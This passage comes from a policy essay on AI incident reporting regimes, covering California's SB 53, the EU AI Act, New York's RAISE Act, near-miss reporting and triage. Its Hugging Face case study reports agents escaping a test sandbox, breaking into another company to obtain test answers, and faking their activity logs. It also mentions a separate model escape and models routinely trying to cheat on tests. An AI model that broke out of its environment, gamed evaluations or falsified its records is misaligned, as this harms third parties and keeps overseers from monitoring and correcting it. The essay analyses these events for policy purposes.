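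Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. The Act's new office both monitors incidents and enforces the law, a combination that Wei and Heim advise governments to consider carefully. The proposed remedies are less burdensome reporting and strong standards on conflicts of interest. Less burdensome reporting should help small businesses and bystanders who have little to hide, but it will do less to persuade a company that expects a penalty.

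In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already proposed combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. All reports would go to an independent external body, such as a government agency or professional association, under common minimum standards. CSET drew partly on healthcare, where it found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

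CSET's hybrid system would give the wide coverage that both Wei and Heim and the Cornell researchers want, and common standards would let analysts combine reports from different sources. But if one agency receives all three kinds of report and has the power to punish, people may be less willing to report voluntarily. CSET's proposal could avoid this problem because it allows voluntary reports to go to a professional group and mandatory ones to a regulator. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents and make safety recommendations, much as the NTSB does for transport.

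## Which events are reported, and when the law should require it

If a system accepts only reports of harm, nobody can learn from it until somebody gets hurt. Wei and Heim suggest also collecting near misses, which are far more common. In a hospital study they cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harm event.

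### How much near misses can teach

The hospital figures cover only MRI scans at one large academic medical centre. They count the incidents that staff reported, and staff may report harmless incidents less reliably than harmful ones. There were about four harmless incidents for each harmful one, but more than 80 for each one that caused major harm, so the ratio also depends on what counts as harm. Near misses probably outnumber harm events in most industries, but the ratio from one industry is a poor guide to another.

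Wei and Heim also write that reducing near misses can reduce harm events, citing a 1999 article on industrial safety. This works only when the two have the same causes. If misleading runway lights cause both near misses and crashes, fixing the lights prevents both. Everyday near misses with AI may share few causes with its worst harms. When a user spots a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer, the near miss came from a model's error, but a criminal who uses a model to plan an attack needs its answers to be right. A fall in near-miss reports may also mean only that people have stopped filing them.

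Wei and Heim say that near misses may be similarly valuable in AI and healthcare if incidents occur in similar proportions. There are reasons to doubt the comparison. Trained staff supervise an MRI scan and know what a normal one looks like, while many chatbot users cannot recognise a dangerous answer. A flaw in a model can also recur in every conversation, so a thousand near misses might reveal no more than the first. A better argument for collecting near misses than any ratio is that one well-documented case could expose a flaw in a product that millions of people use.

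Most near-miss reporting systems are voluntary. Wei and Heim describe a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since no harm occurred. They add that a useful report needs details about the user and the user's interaction with the system.

Finding issues, the conditions that come before an incident, often takes an expert. Wei and Heim therefore think AI issues may need their own channel, although some systems in nuclear power and aviation appear to accept both issues and incidents. They also warn that reports of issues can overwhelm a reporting system, especially if most are ordinary product complaints.

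### Mandates for severe harm, voluntary channels for the rest

In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, the law generally requires reports only of severe harm. Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA. Voluntary channels collect much of the rest. An industry may not learn enough from mandatory reports alone, because severe events are rare and much of the useful information concerns near misses and issues.

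Wei and Heim suggest that mandatory reporting of severe AI incidents could work in phases. A company would send a short report soon after discovering the incident and amend it as its investigation progressed. Officials could use the first report to decide whether they needed to respond, and the company would not have to explain a complex model's behaviour within days.

The threshold for reporting is hard to set, because officials miss new dangers if it is too high and get more reports than they can handle if it is too low. A government could invite reports of anything suspicious, list the types of incident to report, or define a threshold by an outcome, a system's behaviour or a breach of procedure. Wei and Heim say it is unclear which approach suits AI.

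### Evidence from data breaches

The paper's best evidence that a mandate can reduce harm comes from data breaches. All fifty US states require companies to notify people of breaches, but the details of their laws differ. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) uses these differences to estimate the effect of each provision.

Kesari measured rates of identity theft reports since 2000 with data from Consumer Sentinel, the Federal Trade Commission's complaints database. The study used staggered adoption synthetic control, a method that makes use of states adopting provisions at different times. It compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states that closely matches the adopting state's record before the change. The difference between the two after the change is the estimated effect of the provision.

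Requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Wei and Heim suggest that the requirement may have deterred companies from unsafe practices. The basic duty to disclose a breach and the right of individuals to sue each had only a small effect, so it seems to matter that the report goes to someone with the power to act on it.

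Kesari also found that some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% drop in consumer complaints about data breaches.

However, broader reporting was not always better. Kesari found that laws that did not exclude low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by 4%. This may be because people who receive many trivial warnings stop paying attention to them. Or the extra warnings may have led more victims to notice a theft and report it, in which case the number of thefts may not have risen.

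These results come from complaints about a common crime. Severe AI incidents are too rare for the same method to detect a 10% change, so governments would probably have to judge AI reporting mandates by other measures, such as what officials learn from the reports.

### Carmakers and medical devices

Vague rules make a mandate easier to evade. US car safety rules were once unclear about which documents on safety defects manufacturers had to hand over. During investigations, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that a problem was related to safety, or answered requests in confusing and misleading language. One manufacturer later issued a voluntary recall for the same problems the regulator had identified.

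A clear legal duty can produce many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, acting under legal requirements, submit 90% of the reports in "the FDA's central database, MedWatch". The figure probably covers only medical devices, because MedWatch is the FDA's reporting programme and the agency stores device reports in a separate database called MAUDE. The estimate is good evidence that mandates produce most of the device reports the FDA receives, but it does not cover drugs or measure how useful the reports are.

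### The rules in California, the EU and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an unofficial copy, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
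- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

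The first three events all require actual harm, so a developer would not have to report the theft of its most powerful model unless someone was hurt as a result. Only the fourth can cover a near miss or an issue. The law does adopt the phased approach. The first report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and the developer can amend it later.

Wei and Heim cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive fields, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". It requires their providers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.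 Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* adds that the deadlines vary with severity.

New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York gives companies less time to report, 72 hours according to *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, a post on the website of Foxxe Labs, a software company.

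| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models that took large amounts of money and computing power to train |
| What they must report | The four events listed above | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same four events as in California |
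| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay, with deadlines that vary by severity | 72 hours |
| In force | Since January 2026 | Duty since August 2025; AI Office able to enforce it since August 2026 | From 2027 |

The EU's threshold is much lower than California's and also covers rights, but it is less precise. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined, and that industry has complained of confusion. This could give AI companies as much room to argue as carmakers once had.

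### A test case: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents built on the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later.

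Under Wei and Heim's definitions, this was a harm event, because another company suffered a breach and had to deal with it. The definition covers harm before release, so it applies even though the models were undergoing internal tests. The event was also a safety incident. Although Hugging Face experienced a security breach, Wei and Heim use "security incident" only for attacks on an AI system, and in this case the AI system carried out the attack.

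In the earlier stages, the models' hacking ability was a hazard, and putting them in an environment they could escape from created a situation. OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape the day before, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If that escape caused no harm, it was probably a near miss.

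#### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told the news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Nobody died or suffered a reported injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three events. The fourth is more debatable. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to those designed to elicit deception of the developer, so KQED reads it too broadly when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. As Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI was testing hacking ability and, as far as they know, did not design the test to provoke an attack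 on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena were also unsure in July whether the models had used deception, because the public did not yet know if the models had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local reported that an investigation by the research organisation METR, published in late August, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow testified before that investigation was published. The finding makes it much easier to argue that the models deceived OpenAI to subvert its monitoring.

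The remaining requirement is that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial harm and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. On the other hand, the statute's list of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. But the risk must also be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this breach made such an outcome more likely.

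Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that the test is circular. Officials need a report to judge whether an incident points to a greater danger, but this part of the law requires a company to report only if the incident already demonstrates that danger. They also argue that when duties depend on a company's own risk assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them unless the law sets minimum standards for those assessments.

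California's attorney general instead sued OpenAI in November 2026, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI itself had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

#### How EU law treated it

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. One complication is that the Act largely exempts testing of models before they go on the market. At least one model in the breach was unreleased, and an incident involving only unreleased models might fall outside the reporting duty. Wei and Heim's definition does not exclude such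 incidents.

Other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In October the Commission revealed that the AI Office had nevertheless sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

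A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that EU law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. The EU's threshold is lower than California's, but that is of limited use if companies and regulators cannot tell where it lies.

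### Reporting harms that nobody listed

The breach fits what Gailmard and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", which include abilities that nobody expected a model to have. They propose adverse event reporting, which US health regulators have used for decades to find harms that trials missed. A doctor can report that a patient fell ill after taking a drug, even if the doctor does not know whether the drug caused the illness. Analysts then look for patterns across many reports, so the system does not need a complete list of possible harms in advance.

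Gailmard and colleagues still want a narrow mandate that would at first require reports only of precisely defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. They argue that broad or ambiguous duties could discourage participation or fill the system with poor data, and Kesari's result on low-risk breaches offers some support for this. Their split between mandatory and voluntary reporting is close to the one in Wei and Heim's paper.

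It also has the same weakness, because a narrow mandate can only name harms that its drafters thought of. A surprising event will usually be left to voluntary reporting, where the company decides how much to reveal. This is roughly what happened in California. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that, across the United States, companies have no broad legal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws may apply if an incident exposes personal data or would matter to a public company's investors.

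Arnold and Llerena would instead judge an event by whether it is likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks. Examples include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safeguards. Model theft and loss of control would count even without harm. GovAI likewise wants mandates to cover near misses and internal testing. Three of the four reporting triggers in the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal bill, require no harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

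The main risk is too many reports. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every surprising act could make the few that matter hard to find. Arnold and Llerena want reports to contain more detail than current state laws require, but they would ease the burden by making the timing flexible. A company could send a simple notice first and a full report later if writing the full report would interfere with containing the problem. It could report less urgent events periodically.

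## What happens after a report is filed

In the mature models of safety learning that Wei and Heim describe, someone investigates, classifies and analyses each reported incident. The organisations involved then develop a fix, put it in place and monitor whether it works. These steps are needed because filing a report does not itself prevent the next incident.

Anthropic's accidental visa applications show what these steps could involve. An investigator would establish that the practice form failed to load and that the model then found the real one. The case would be classified with other tests in which a model reached live systems. An analyst comparing those cases might find that test environments often leave a route to the open internet. The fix could be to block that route, and the way to test the fix would be to break the practice form on purpose and watch what the model does.

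Wei and Heim judge this cycle immature in AI because researchers have not agreed on how to classify incidents, investigate them or evaluate fixes. Many developers also reveal too little about their models for outsiders to do this work. Wei and Heim left investigation and analysis out of their review, so their advice on this stage is less detailed than on who should report.

### Classifying and investigating AI incidents

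Sidhu and colleagues found that incident classification was still unsettled in 2026. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to the whole database. Some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm. Schemes based on technology also become outdated. In one designed before transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other".

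Wei and Heim treat the lack of an agreed classification scheme as a sign of immaturity. Sidhu and colleagues partly disagree, arguing that definitions of an incident must eventually match because legal duties depend on them, but that several classification schemes can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. That seems right for a single database, but finding patterns across several databases requires at least one scheme that they all use.

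Researchers have made some progress on investigation methods. Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan for tracing the failures of AI agents. Investigators look for causes in the system, such as its training data, and in its surroundings, such as the tools it could use or instructions that an attacker planted. They also look for errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misreading a request. The framework specifies which activity logs investigators need. Those logs may contain users' private conversations, and removing names does not always stop an attacker from recovering sensitive information.

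Regulators and researchers disagree about how much detail on causes an initial report should include. The European Commission's form asks for a likely cause at first and leaves the root cause to a final report, while the OECD and CSET want detailed causal categories from the start. A short report is enough if an investigation follows. If none does, the report may be the only information analysts get, so a detailed one is better.

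### Reporting, sharing and disclosure

Other developers can learn from an incident only if they hear about it, and a report to a regulator may never reach them. OpenAI's notice to the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach counts as reporting, and its public statement counts as disclosure. Sharing would require OpenAI and its competitors to exchange what they know about such breaches.

Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among AI firms, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. It covers only national security and public safety risks, and it is unclear how the firms use the agreement. In its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for timely information to reach the right people.

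Public disclosure can prompt other companies to check their own records. Matias and Zhang report that after the Hugging Face breach became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A confidential report to one government might not have had that effect. But Wei and Heim warn that details of security weaknesses, and perhaps of misuse, can help attackers. A developer could publish what happened and give the technical details only to trusted parties.

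### How reports move between agencies and countries

Pesticide reporting in the United States has five levels, and local systems pass information up to state and national ones. The lower levels can handle cases of limited interest and send on those that others can learn from. Wei and Heim find that national and international systems generally concentrate on incidents that are severe, point to greater risks or hold lessons for a whole industry.

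The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it can join the agency's international one. The same rule would currently leave an international AI system with few members, because few countries require AI incident reports.

Agencies can also sort reports for the people who file them. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that accepts many kinds of report, forwarding those on environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and those on railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. A similar centre for AI would spare people from working out which agency is responsible.

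US cybersecurity reporting lacks such coordination. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 report in which the Department of Homeland Security counted at least 45 federal incident reporting requirements across 22 agencies, some of them duplicates. This fragmentation makes the data hard to combine, and the extra paperwork can discourage people from reporting.

AI reporting could develop the same way. A developer may already have to consider California's law, the EU's AI Act and the voluntary federal channels. Deadlines differ even within the AI Act. For high-risk systems, Sidhu and colleagues list two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents.

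California, New York and Illinois share a definition, which limits the problem but does not create a common form or a single place to send reports. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record would make AI harms easier to deal with, and incompatible reports would make that record harder to build.

### When there are too many reports

Even a well-organised agency may receive more reports than it can handle. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated an overloaded supervisor in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. They expected overload partly because the OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023. That count relies on media reports, so some of the rise may reflect greater press interest in AI.

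In the simulation, an average of 42 reports arrive each month: 25 from ordinary users, 12 from crowdsourced projects such as public testing events, and 5 from experts. Each report has a handling cost, a potential damage *d* and an accessibility *a* between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The supervisor can calculate a priority score from the last two:

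*p* = log(1 + *a* × *d*)

Cebrian and colleagues compared four policies for choosing which reports to handle, running each one 100 times over 15 simulated months. In the simulation, a supervisor observes reports for three months and then receives enough capacity to cover half the average monthly handling cost. Damage and cost are in arbitrary units. The scores use a logarithm to keep a few extreme cases from dominating them.

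| Policy | Average potential damage per handled report | Average cost per handled report |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 |
| At random | 205 | 8.2 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 |
| High priority, balanced across types of risk | 458 | 9.7 |

Reports handled under the highest-priority policy had about three times the potential damage of those handled in order of arrival. They also cost more, so the same capacity could handle about a quarter fewer reports, but the policy still addressed more than twice as much potential damage per unit of cost.

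Much of this result follows from the assumptions. A supervisor who selects reports partly by damage will handle more damaging ones. Cebrian and colleagues also assumed that experts report more serious problems, with a damage scale five times that of ordinary users, so the simulation cannot show that experts find the worst problems.

To study changes over time, Cebrian and colleagues added a rule that people report more when the supervisor handles a larger share of their group's reports, and less when it handles a smaller share. Another rule made each type of risk rarer when the supervisor dealt with it and let it return when neglected. Under a policy that favoured high-priority reports, experts had more incentive to report, while users and crowdsourced projects had less. Security and alignment problems declined, but problems with content moderation and user experience came back.

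Cebrian and colleagues then applied the first-come and highest-priority policies to about 152,000 toxic conversations from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They estimated damage and cost from an automatic toxicity detector's scores, and accessibility from conversation length. The highest-priority policy again reached the high-damage cases sooner. However, the data did not include incident reports, and the scores did not measure harm to anyone. The exercise shows that the method can sort real data, but it does not show that the method would prevent harm or that people would react as the feedback rules assume.

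Reports from ordinary users matter for other reasons too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that harms that look minor individually can be severe in aggregate. A supervisor could record and classify every report but investigate only a few, which would preserve the data needed to spot these cumulative harms.

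California will have to make these choices soon. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 written by Scott Singer (lead), Wei and others, identifies the triage of incident information as a choice that will shape the state's risk management for years. Wei and Heim's earlier paper deals with overload mainly through reporting thresholds and routing, while the Carnegie report puts more weight on what officials do with the reports that still arrive. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie writers, has since joined the California office that receives incident reports.

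The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. If the aim is to gather evidence, a surprising incident that caused little damage may deserve attention before a familiar one that caused more.

### Lawsuits, protection and missing records

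Individuals and companies often cite fear of liability and uncertainty about the law as reasons not to report. One concern is that a candid report could be used against them in a lawsuit, since each side can demand documents from the other during legal discovery. Companies that share safety information with competitors may also worry about antitrust law. Wei and Heim suggest that governments clarify these legal questions before asking for reports.

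Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected reports from discovery. This is good evidence that physicians worry about lawsuits, but the survey didn't measure whether they actually reported more. AI companies might respond differently, since they can weigh the legal protection against commercial secrecy and their reputation.

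Wei and Heim also warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect a court to see them. Manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad protective orders, which restrict who may see evidence in a case, to keep product defects from the public.

If reports were fully protected from discovery, an injured person might be unable to prove a claim, and companies would have less reason to be careful because they would be less likely to pay damages. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs, messages and test results open to discovery. The company could then explain its mistakes in the report without hiding evidence that already existed. The government could also withhold protection in the most serious cases, as with ASRS.

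The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. Auditors approved by regulators could help detect false reports.

### Independent investigation and follow-up

GovAI's September 2026 brief, written by Zaheed Kara, goes further than Wei and Heim on what should follow a report. Voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents found concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. GovAI also points out that the EU does not require independent investigations or the routine sharing of lessons between developers. It makes seven recommendations:

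| GovAI's recommendation | Wei and Heim's position |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary but could be mandatory |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | An incident can occur before a model's release |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Investigation should follow reporting, but AI lacks agreed methods |
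| Require more reliable ways to attribute actions to AI agents | Technical methods of detecting incidents are outside the paper's scope |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Firms that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records |
| Test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports | Liability protection is common in voluntary systems and can encourage reporting |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | Fixes and monitoring are part of safety learning, with no specific duty proposed |

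The biggest addition to Wei and Heim's proposals would be independent investigation. They praise the NTSB's work on transport accidents but do not propose an equivalent for AI, although CSET did in 2024. The Hugging Face case supports the idea, because an outside organisation, METR, discovered the faked activity logs. It also shows that preserving data may not be enough, since investigators need logs that the agents could not have altered.

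Mandatory near-miss reporting is a harder case because it would go beyond normal practice in the industries that Wei and Heim studied, and because a company can meet a legal duty with a report that reveals very little. A safe harbour might encourage candour, and a trial would let officials see whether companies reported earlier and in more detail. The trial's terms would need to specify what protection companies receive and which agencies must honour it, since the federal task force can only recommend leniency.

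These proposals are not entirely independent of the original paper. Wei and Heim began that paper at GovAI, and the Carnegie report lists Wei as working there again. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker support than agreement among unconnected researchers.

Checking a fix may be the hardest step. Developers can often patch a security flaw, but Wei and Heim note that AI safety incidents are probabilistic and harder to address in the model itself. A model that behaves well in a hundred repeat tests may still fail the next. Regulators that follow up on a developer's plan would therefore need to decide how many tests to require and what failure rate to accept.
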